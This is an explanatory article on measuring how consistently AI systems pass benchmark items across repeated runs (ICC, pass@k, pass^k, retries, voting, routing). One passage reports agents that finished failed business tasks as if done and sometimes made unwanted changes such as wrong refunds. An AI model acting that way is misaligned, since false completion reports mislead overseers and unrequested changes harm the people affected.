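Few publications report an ICC, but many report enough to calculate one. Two common figures are pass^2, the probability that both of two runs on an item succeed, and pass@2, the probability that at least one does, each averaged over items. A third is the standard deviation of the score across full runs. The table shows all three for 100 items at a pass rate of 60%.

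| How p is distributed | pass^2 | pass@2 | Standard deviation between full runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subset | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 1 |
| Mixture (40 at 1, 40 at 0.5, 20 at 0) | 50% | 70% | 3.2 points | 0.58 |
| Equal chance | 36% | 84% | 4.9 points | 0 |

Since pass^2 is simply E[p²], subtracting μ² gives the between-item variance:

ICC = (pass^2 − μ²) / μ(1−μ)

For pass@2, note that an item fails both runs with probability (1−p)², so pass@2 is the average of 1 − (1−p)², which is 2μ − E[p²]. Taking away μ leaves μ − E[p²], the within-item variance. In other words, the improvement from allowing a second attempt equals the within-item variance, 10 percentage points in the mixture. This gives:

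ICC = 1 − (pass@2 − μ) / μ(1−μ)

With three runs per item, the share of items that passed in some runs and failed in others is, on average, three times the within-item variance. In AM-Bench's comparison, 23.5% of GPT-Sol's items and 17.7% of GLM-5.3's had mixed results, so their within-item variances are about 0.078 and 0.059. Calculating the ICCs also requires the two models' pass rates. A pass@10 alone is less useful because it depends on higher powers of p, so calculating the ICC from it requires assuming a distribution for p, such as the beta.

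The standard deviation between full runs takes a little more work. The score of a full run is the average of n results. If the results are independent, their variances add, and dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance between full runs = (within-item variance) / n

Differences between items don't appear here because every full run contains the same items. Rearranging, with SD for the standard deviation written as a fraction:

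ICC = 1 − n × SD² / μ(1−μ)

In the mixture, 100 × 0.032² is about 0.10, which leads back to 0.58.

This third calculation is the least dependable because publications often base the standard deviation on only a few runs. In the mixture, a standard deviation from five full runs will fall between about 1.1 and 5.3 points 95% of the time, so the ICC calculated from it could be 0.95 or below zero. More items wouldn't narrow this range as a proportion of the standard deviation. Results for individual items give much more precise estimates. Wang simulated 100 questions, each with a p of one half, and estimated the run-to-run variance from five runs in both ways. The estimates based on full-run scores had about 500 times the variance of those based on individual questions.

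Many published "±" values are standard errors calculated as the square root of μ(1−μ)/n, which depends only on the pass rate and the number of items. Wang criticizes the tables in Meta's Llama 3 report for this. On 100 items at 60%, the formula gives 4.9 points for the fixed subset, the mixture and equal chance alike, so putting it into the last equation would always give an ICC of zero. Other standard errors also cover the choice of items. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) writes the variance of a score from k runs per item as the within-item variance divided by nk, plus the between-item variance divided by n. Only the first term measures how much the score would vary if someone ran the same benchmark again.

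### What a high or low ICC can mean

The ICC depends on both the system and the set of items, so it can change even when the system's behavior on each item does not. Removing the 20 hopeless items from the mixture raises the pass rate to 75% and lowers the ICC from 0.58 to 0.33. Adding 100 more hopeless items to the original set raises the ICC to 0.76. A benchmark with many very easy and very hard items will make almost any system look consistent by this measure.

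A low ICC can also occur when results are consistent. If every item has a p of 0.05, there is no between-item variance, so the ICC is 0. Yet two runs on the same item agree 90% of the time, because both nearly always fail. Two runs on different items would agree just as often, and the ICC measures only agreement beyond that level. For two runs, it is the same as Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two graders that corrects for chance in this way.

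Mustahsan and colleagues borrow a scale from medical research on which an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is good, and they recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% of attempts correctly, with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly, with an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate, but their figures imply a within-item variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. Two runs on the same question therefore give different results about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-5 is, however, more likely to repeat a success. After one correct answer, it gets the same question right again about 79% of the time, compared with about 35% for GPT-4o. Publishing the within-item variance next to the ICC lets readers see both facts. Mustahsan and colleagues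 also recommend this, and they caution that the ICC can be low because the questions vary little in difficulty.

All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent. Stored answers violate this assumption and raise the ICC. Disturbances that affect a whole run, such as an hour of slow servers, can also distort the ICC because they make results on different items rise and fall together. Full-run scores then vary more than the within-item variance alone would produce, so an ICC calculated from their standard deviation comes out too low. Such problems are hard to detect afterwards. Zhou and colleagues, for example, could not check for drift over time because they sent all five runs of a problem to the provider in one batch and did not know the order in which it processed them.

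The within-item part also includes any noise from the grader, unless the evaluator measures that noise separately. In the same experiment, 7.3% of runs failed for exceeding the time limit, and identical code can pass or fail that limit depending on how busy the judging computer is.

Neither part shows the effect of choices that stay the same in every run, such as the wording and the grader. A strict grader, for example, lowers p on some items, and repeating the runs won't reveal this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the split by also varying the wording, the temperature and the judge. It applies this method to 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three language models as judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreements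 between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Chance between repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%.

### Fuller models

The formulas above give a single estimate of each variance, without a measure of its uncertainty. One way to measure that uncertainty is to resample the items. Zhou and colleagues did this for GPT-4.1's ICC of 0.78 and got a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.86. Another way is to fit a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each item's p as a draw from a distribution whose average and spread are unknown, and estimates all of these values together. Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES (2025) to fit such models to AI evaluations. The output is a range of plausible values for the spread, none of which can be negative.

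Such a model also improves the estimate for each item by using the results on the others. We did this informally for an item that passed six times out of six. With the beta curve we fitted to the mixture, the estimate for that item is about 0.96.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, take a simpler Bayesian approach that gives each item its own prior, a starting assumption about its chance of success. If the prior treats all values of p as equally likely, an item with six passes in six runs gets an estimate of 0.875, regardless of the results on other items. Their formulas need no simulation and work for graded scores as well as passes and failures. They also let an evaluator keep adding runs until the intervals are narrow enough.

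A hierarchical model can also include known features of the items, such as their subject, to account for some of the between-item variance. NIST fitted related models, called generalized linear mixed models, to the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The chemistry questions were harder for the language models than the physics and biology ones. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models.

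## What do repeated attempts reveal, and when do retries help?

Two runs per item are enough to calculate an ICC, but someone deciding whether to retry a failed task needs to know what five or ten attempts would achieve. Pass@2 and pass^2 extend to any number of runs, k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs on an item succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over items.

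### One success, or nothing but successes

If an item has success probability p and the runs are independent, all k runs fail with probability (1−p)ᵏ and all k succeed with probability pᵏ. So:

pass@k = average over items of 1 − (1−p)ᵏ

pass^k = average over items of pᵏ

Pass@k became popular through research on code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, on 164 programming problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of k programs passed its tests, as Kulal and colleagues had done in 2019. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100. For three sample problems, they give p, the chance that a single program passes, as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. In 100 attempts, at least one success is almost certain on the first two problems and has a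 39% chance on the third.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service agents. The paper argued that pass@k suits tasks where the aim is to find a solution and a test can confirm it. An agent that handles refunds has to be right every time, so pass^k measures the chance that every attempt succeeds.

Both papers estimate their measure by counting. Suppose an item passes c of m runs. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k of those runs. All the chosen runs are passes in C(c, k) of the choices and failures in C(m−c, k), which gives unbiased estimates for any k up to m:

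pass^k ≈ average over items of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − average over items of C(m−c, k) / C(m, k)

For k = 2, this means counting pairs of runs, as before, so an item with three passes in five runs contributes 0.3 to pass^2 and 0.9 to pass@2. Substituting an item's observed pass rate for p in the formulas makes pass^k too high on average and pass@k too low. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) still defines pass^k this way.

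### Where the two curves level off

The table shows both measures, in per cent, for three cases with a pass rate of 60%: the fixed subset, the mixture (40 safe, 40 uncertain and 20 hopeless items) and equal chance.

| Runs (k) | Fixed subset: pass@k | Fixed subset: pass^k | Mixture: pass@k | Mixture: pass^k | Equal chance: pass@k | Equal chance: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
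| 2 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 84 | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 75 | 45 | 94 | 22 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 79 | 41 | 99 | 8 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| No limit | 60 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 0 |

With enough runs, any item with p above 0 passes at least once, so pass@k approaches the share of such items. Any item with p below 1 eventually fails, so pass^k approaches the share of items with p equal to 1. In the mixture, pass@k approaches 80% and pass^k approaches 40%, and the 40-point gap is the share of uncertain items.

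Real curves can take a great many runs to level off. An item with a 0.99 chance of success passes 20 runs in a row 82% of the time, and an item with a 0.001 chance fails 1,000 runs in a row 37% of the time. Lucky guesses also raise pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

Every point on the curve must also use the same settings. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100. If a publication reports each figure at its own best temperature, the two figures describe different sets of p values, and an ICC calculated from them would be meaningless.

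### GPT-5 tries 290 problems 32 times

*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) plots the pass@k curve for difficult mathematics. It comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. FrontierMath is the institute's benchmark of original problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model can't realistically guess them. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting 32 times on 290 unpublished problems from the benchmark's three lower tiers, with ten times the usual token limit so that no attempt ran out of tokens.

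| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

GPT-5's pass rate was 29%, but over repeated attempts it solved 134 of the 290 problems, or 46%, at least once. The total would have stayed at 29% if it could solve only a fixed subset, and would almost certainly have reached all 290 if it had an equal 29% chance on every problem.

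Epoch AI doesn't report an ICC, but it can be calculated. The gain from a second run equals the within-item variance, here 0.054. GPT-5 solved 85 of 290 problems on a single run, so the total variance is 0.293 × 0.707, or 0.207. The ICC is 1 − 0.054/0.207, or about 0.74. (The rounded scores of 29% and 35% would give 0.71.) Under a beta curve with a mean of 0.293 and this ICC, GPT-5 would solve about 51% of the problems at least once in 32 runs. It actually solved 46%, which suggests that more problems have a p at or very near 0 than the curve predicts.

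Each doubling of the runs added about one percentage point less than the previous doubling. Epoch AI extrapolated that pattern to a ceiling below 50%, then tested this by giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved. GPT-5 solved none of them. This rules out a large reserve of problems that GPT-5 would solve with another 100 attempts, but its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 3% on any one of the ten.

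Epoch AI acknowledges that such experiments can't distinguish a zero chance of success from a very small one. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and GPT-5 gets each right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem on any one attempt is then 1 in 1,024, and it would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. Epoch AI would still call that problem within reach. If all ten test problems were like this, there would be a 38% chance of GPT-5 failing all 1,000 extra attempts.

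Some problems may also have had a p of zero because the answer key was wrong. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for errors in 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The update corrected 123 problems in the three lower tiers and removed five. A wrong answer key also explained the only unsolved problem in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gave the model Llama-3-70B 10,000 attempts at each of 128 school mathematics problems.

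Epoch AI added 95 runs of other models and set-ups to the 32 runs of GPT-5. This raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57%, or 165 problems. Epoch AI guessed that unlimited reruns of all these models would raise this share to less than 70%. That guess applied to the models of October 2025 and to an answer key that Epoch AI has since revised.

Two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, a separate set of even harder problems, also fell between the two extremes. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each run and eight in total, so it solved four problems both times. If every problem had had the same chance of being solved, the runs would have shared fewer than one solved problem on average. The two runs used different software, which may explain some of the differences between them. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven in its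 June 2026 update, so scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable.

### Why some curves keep climbing

Epoch AI had some reason to expect a steeper curve, because other experiments had found that pass@k kept growing over thousands of runs. Brown and colleagues took up to 10,000 samples per problem from a range of models. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. For most of the models and tasks, the logarithm of pass@k was roughly proportional to k raised to a fixed power (a power law).

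The chance of failing every attempt at any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. At a p of 0.5, it halves with each extra attempt. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this exponential fall for individual problems in Brown and colleagues' data, and showed how the average across problems can still follow a power law.

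Problems with a high chance of success per run (p) drop out of the unsolved group quickly, so after k runs the remaining ones mostly have a p below about 1/k. How fast the unsolved share shrinks depends on how many problems have a very low p. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected unsolved share after k runs is the average of (1−p)ᵏ, which is 1/(k+1), so about 9% of problems remain unsolved after 10 runs, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. If every problem had a p of 0.5, only 0.1% would remain after 10 runs.

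Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then for large k the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so we can infer the distribution's shape near zero from a power law in the average. For a beta curve, b equals α. The beta curve that matches GPT-5's first two FrontierMath figures has α ≈ 0.10, so ten times as many runs would cut the unsolved share by only about a fifth.

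They also use the result to forecast pass@k. They fit a distribution to the number of successes on each problem and calculate the curve from that, rather than extending the measured curve. In tests on artificial data, this estimated b with about a tenth of the error of extending the curve. The forecast still depends on the shape of the distribution below the smallest p that the runs can detect. If some problems have a p of exactly zero, pass@k levels off below 100% and the power law eventually stops holding. On a set of competitive programming problems, none of the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested solved anything in 10,000 attempts.

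### Similar scores, very different reliability

τ-bench, which introduced pass^k, has an agent serve customers of an online shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, passed 61.2% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. An equal chance on every task would have given 0.612⁸, or about 2%, and a fixed subset 61.2%. If p followed a beta curve, the ICC would be about 0.4. The agent ran at a temperature of 0 and the simulated customer at 1, so much of the variation probably came from what the customer wrote.

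Those are results from 2024, although τ-bench itself is still in use. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on it, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer benchmarks have adopted pass^k as well. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Four of the models make two revealing pairs:

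| Model | Pass rate | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks always passed | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 0.85 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 0.47 |

The ICCs are calculated from the published standard errors. Squaring a standard error and multiplying by 507 gives the variance of the observed pass rates across tasks, and applying the previous section's correction for luck to that variance gives the ICC.

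GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass rate, but Astra passed 46% of the tasks every time and 71% at least once, while Kimi-K3 passed 13% every time and 94% at least once. Astra therefore comes much closer to having a fixed set of tasks it solves.

Li and colleagues report slightly higher pass^20 figures, 46.9% for Astra and 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because they use the shortcut. A task that passed 19 of 20 runs scores 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, under this method. The unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than 20 passes, and they chose the shortcut because those zeros make weak models hard to compare.

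A low pass^k can also mislead on its own. A pass^3 of zero means only that an agent passed no task all three times, so an agent that passed every task twice out of three would also score zero. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, reports a pass^3 of zero for 11 of 13 agents on one category of tasks and concludes that the poor performance persists when agents try the same tasks again. Supporting that conclusion also requires pass@3. When pass^3 and pass@3 are equal, as they were for GPT-6 Astra on another category, no task had mixed results.

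### Retrying with a checker

Someone who can recognise a correct result, undo a bad one and start again gets pass@k. Suppose she allows up to five attempts at each of 100 tasks and stops at the first success:

| How p is distributed | Expected tasks solved | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed subset | 60 | 260 |
| Mixture | 79 | 218 |
| Equal chance | 99 | 165 |

On the fixed subset, 200 of the 260 attempts go to tasks that the system can't do, where retries don't help.

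Past failures can also help users decide whether to retry. In the mixture, the chance of passing the next attempt is 25% after one failure, 17% after two, and 3% after five, because by then nearly all the remaining tasks are hopeless. If every task had an equal chance of passing, that chance would stay at 60% after any number of failures. An evaluator who has run a benchmark several times can use these results to decide when users should give up.

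With retries, a cheap model can solve more problems than an expensive one. Brown and colleagues had a DeepSeek model make five attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the coding benchmark. At least one attempt succeeded on 29.6% of the problems, at a total cost of $10.80. A single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost $51. The models and prices are from 2024. The comparison also assumes that the benchmark's tests are available to pick out the successful attempt, and a programmer fixing a new bug usually has no such tests.

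Checker errors matter most on the hardest tasks. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each attempt, about 97% of the accepted answers are correct. If the chance is 10%, this drops to 69%. If the chance is zero, every accepted answer is wrong, and the checker will accept at least one in 20 attempts 64% of the time. Real checkers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In a set of programming contest problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

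An agent's own report is not a reliable way to tell whether it succeeded. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs. In 67% of them, the agent had changed something in the company's records, met no explicit error in its last tool response and finished as if the job were done. A supervisor looking only for signs of trouble would have accepted these runs. In 43% of the failures, the agent had also made unwanted changes. Benchmark software restores the database before the next attempt, but a company would first have to find and reverse each unwanted change, such as a wrong refund.

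### Voting without a checker

When nobody can check the answers, a common alternative is to run the system several times and take the most frequent answer. On a question with two possible answers, a majority of five runs is correct with probability

10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵

This raises a p of 0.6 to 0.68 but lowers a p of 0.4 to 0.32. Voting makes the system more consistent, whether it tends to be right or wrong. As the number of runs grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which p is above one half, plus half the share on which p is exactly one half.

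So the effect of voting on a 60% pass rate depends on how p is distributed across questions. If p is 0.6 on every question, a majority vote over five attempts raises the rate to 68%. Voting doesn't change the rate for a fixed subset of solved questions, or for the mixture, whose uncertain questions all have a p of exactly 0.5. If p is 1 on a third of the questions and 0.4 on the rest, the pass rate is again 60%, but voting lowers it to 54.5%.

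When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered, but it still has to be the most common. Brown and colleagues sampled solutions to mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model that scores each solution. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest gain in accuracy from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra samples produced correct answers to more problems, but too rarely to win a vote.

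Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in programming. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems when it generated one program per problem. When it generated 100 per problem and they submitted the one with the highest average token probability, it solved 44.5%. When they used the tests to choose the program, it solved 77.5%.

### Repeating a job, and sending it elsewhere

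If a system repeats the same job with nobody watching, the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. A nightly report that succeeds with probability 0.95 has only a 21% chance of running for 30 nights without a failure.

However, it is easy to misapply pass^k to a series of different tasks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* gives the example of an agent with a 70% chance of success on a flight-rebooking task. The agent has a 97% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 34.3% chance of handling three requests in a row. That is correct for three attempts at one task. If the three requests are different tasks drawn at random, the chance that all succeed is the pass rate cubed, no matter how the chance of success varies between tasks. At a 70% pass rate, this is again 34.3%. A system that always solves the same 70% of tasks therefore has a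 pass^3 of 70%, but completes three random requests only 34.3% of the time.

*CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, calls pass^3 the meaningful measure of reliability because the work has to succeed on every case. But if each case comes up only once, the chance of a day without errors depends on the pass rate. Pass^k becomes useful when cases recur, or when a clinic can identify the kinds of case the system handles reliably and give it only those.

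Routing, the last of these options, helps when a model can solve only a fixed subset of tasks. Retrying and voting can't solve a task with a p of zero, but another model or a person may. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other system in Epoch AI's collection had solved, probably because it was the only one that could search the web. GPT-5, over 32 runs, solved just one problem that nothing else had solved. On any of those 14 problems, a single run of a system with a search tool was probably more useful than another dozen runs of GPT-5.

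Routing requires results for individual tasks, or at least for kinds of task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares repeated runs task by task because pass^k is an average and doesn't show which tasks became more or less reliable after a change. Even broad categories can help. In Li and colleagues' results, Kimi-K3 had the highest pass rate on retail tasks (82%), GPT-5.4 on travel bookings (68%), and Claude Opus 5 in the other three areas. Sending each area to its best model would give an overall pass rate of 70.5%, compared with 66.5% for Claude Opus 5 alone. The gain on new tasks would probably be somewhat smaller, because this calculation uses the same runs to choose the best models and to measure their advantage.

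## Which picture do AI systems fit?

Almost every AI system that researchers have run repeatedly falls between solving a fixed set of items and having an equal chance of solving each one. Most are closer to the first, with an ICC between about 0.5 and 0.8. But at least a quarter of the items usually pass in some runs and fail in others, and for a few systems more than half do.

### Coding agents

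METR measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. It pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long people took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

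On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, it would have had mixed results on about 97% of them over six runs.

These thirds give a range for the ICC. Each mixed task passed one to five of its six runs, so the within-item variance is between 0.056 and 0.10. With a pass rate of about 50%, the ICC is then between 0.60 and 0.78.

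All of these tasks take people a similar amount of time, yet GPT-5 always solved some and never solved others. A task's length is therefore a weak predictor of whether GPT-5 will solve it, and much of the uncertainty in a "50% chance" comes from not knowing which kind of task is next. METR describes this breakdown only for GPT-5, although its chart and public data also cover later models' success rates on each task. Such a count would be less informative for the newest models, because METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

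Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, with ten full runs for each of the 12 set-ups. They give pass@5 and pass^5 for two of the set-ups. One is DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, in the R2E-Gym scaffold. The other is Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral, in their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent. The table compares the results, in per cent, with what each extreme would give at the same pass rate.

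| Agent | Pass rate | Measure | Fixed subset | Measured | Equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4 | pass@5 | 34.4 | 52.9 | 87.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4 | pass^5 | 34.4 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 | pass@5 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 99.4 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 | pass^5 | 63.5 | 49.1 | 10.3 |

Three of the four measured values are closer to the fixed-subset prediction, while DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 is slightly closer to the equal-chance prediction. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of problems solved in some but not all of the five runs, which is 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2.

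Full-run scores had standard deviations of 1.5 points for DeepSWE-preview and 1.1 for Devstral-2, which give ICCs of 0.50 and 0.74. But with only ten runs, DeepSWE-preview's true standard deviation could be between 1.0 and 2.7 points, so its ICC could be anywhere from close to zero to 0.77.

The pass@5 and pass^5 figures narrow the possible range of the ICC, because a mixed problem passed between one and four of its five runs. The ICC is between 0.50 and 0.67 for DeepSWE-preview and between 0.65 and 0.77 for Devstral-2. Beta curves with ICCs of 0.60 and 0.72, respectively, reproduce all four published figures to within 1.5 points.

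A mixed result can start with a trivial difference. In one example, Qwen3-32B tried twice, at temperature 0, to add a method to a class called Paginator in the web framework Django. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code." The first run searched only the file presumed to contain the class, and it later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the code. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

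### Search agents

Mustahsan and colleagues tested their search agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has 165 questions at three levels. The easiest need at most one tool and about five steps, while the hardest may need any number of tools and steps. FRAMES has 824 questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, and the team used a random 50 of them.

The ICCs ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on its easiest. The researchers' formula does not correct for luck, which raises the ICC by less than 0.01 with 64 runs per question. The effect is larger for o4-mini deep research, an agent they ran only eight times per question. The correction lowers its published ICCs from 0.62 to 0.60 on GAIA and from 0.66 to 0.65 on FRAMES. Some of the within-item variance may also come from the test itself, because the researchers counted any run longer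 than 120 seconds as wrong and did not check the consistency of the language model they used as a grader.

On FRAMES, GPT-5 with web search had the highest accuracy of the eight systems, 77.3%, and the lowest ICC, 0.496. That ICC counts as poor reliability on the clinical scale that Mustahsan and colleagues use. GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 63.5% and an ICC of 0.735. Two runs of GPT-5 on the same question give different results about 18% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

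GPT-5's inconsistency is an advantage for someone who can check the answers. After a correct answer, GPT-5 has an 89% chance of getting the same question right again, almost the same as GPT-4o's 90%. After a wrong answer, GPT-5 has a 39% chance of getting the question right on the next run, compared with only 17% for GPT-4o. But with only 50 questions, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference between the two models.

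### An agent with mostly mixed results

In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) report results from a much less consistent agent. PHREEQC is a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals, and the benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions about its results. The agent has to write an input file, run the simulation, find the right value in the output and choose one of four answers. In the version the researchers ran more than once, the agent first gets an outline of the output and then requests specific sections.

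They ran GPT-5.1 four times on every question. The table compares the results with the two extremes at a pass rate of 50%.

| Correct answers in four runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, fixed subset | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Questions, measured | 40 | 44 | 34 | 40 | 42 |
| Questions, equal chance | 12.5 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 12.5 |

GPT-5.1 had mixed results on 118 questions, or 59%. The counts give an ICC of about 0.35 and a within-item variance of 0.16, which means two runs on the same question give different results 32% of the time. Guessing may explain part of this variation, since an agent that chose at random among the four answers would get mixed results on 68% of questions over four runs.

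This much chance makes it hard to compare single runs. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 without the simulator, and it answered 78 questions correctly. With the simulator, it got 32 of those (41%) wrong, and they conclude that tools also make a model fail questions it could already answer. But when GPT-5.1 answers a question correctly with the simulator, it has about a 32% chance of getting it wrong in an identical second run. Many of the 32 failures may therefore be due to chance. Several runs in each condition would show how many of those questions GPT-5.1 is really more likely to get wrong with the simulator.

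### Do whole runs go well or badly?

GPT-5.1's overall score on the chemistry questions also varied a great deal. It was 49.0%, 55.5% and 48.0% in three reruns, a standard deviation of 4.1 points. If the results on different questions were independent, a within-item variance of 0.16 would produce a standard deviation of only 2.8 points. Even if every question had a 50% chance of being answered correctly, the standard deviation would be only 3.5 points. Something that affects a whole run, such as a slow server, could explain the excess.

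Chance could explain it too. When the true standard deviation is 2.8 points, three runs will show one of 4.1 or more about 13% of the time, and GPT-5.1 was the most variable of the five agents that Zhang and colleagues reran. The scores therefore don't establish a run-wide effect. (The counts in the table imply an average score of 50.0%, while the published scores of the four runs average 51.6%. This discrepancy makes almost no difference to the ICC.)

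Three reruns are also too few to show that an agent is steady. An agent with a true standard deviation of 2.8 points can have a measured standard deviation anywhere from about 0.5 to 5.5 points in three reruns. Zhang and colleagues treat GPT-5.2's standard deviation of only 0.8 points as evidence that its results are much more reproducible than GPT-5.1's, but GPT-5.2 might have nearly as many mixed questions as GPT-5.1.

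A larger experiment suggests that run-wide effects are usually small. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten prompting methods on one model, and one simple prompting method on 12 models. It repeated each combination 30 times on six benchmarks, from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets, and divided the variance in the results among sources such as benchmark, system and item. Differences between repeated full runs accounted for 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of methods and 0.6% in the comparison of models.

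Chance may matter more than these figures indicate, because they measure only how far a run's average rises or falls. If one item changes from a pass to a failure and another does the opposite, the average stays the same. None of the sources of variation that Potatmitis and colleagues list covers such changes, so they fall into the unexplained remainder, which is 24.8% for methods and 26.7% for models. Potatmitis and colleagues leave the analysis of variation within individual problems to future work.

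Chance on individual items also shifts a run's average slightly. On benchmarks of 50 to 109 items, like these, this shift should account for about 0.2% to 0.5% of the variance. The 0.6% for models is barely above that range, but the 1.2% for methods suggests a small effect on whole runs.

The remainder also gives a rough upper limit for the typical ICC. The total variance here includes differences between systems and between benchmarks, which are absent when we test one system on one benchmark. Without them, chance would make up more than about a quarter of the variance, so the average ICC would be below about 0.74.

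### The measurements side by side

An asterisk marks a value calculated from published figures. The last two rows are from the business tasks that Li and colleagues ran 20 times each.

| System and benchmark | Pass rate | Runs per item | Mixed items | Two runs differ | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours | about 50%* | 6 | about 33% | 11–20%* | 0.60–0.78* |
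| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 10 | 37% in five runs* | 15–22%* | 0.50–0.67* |
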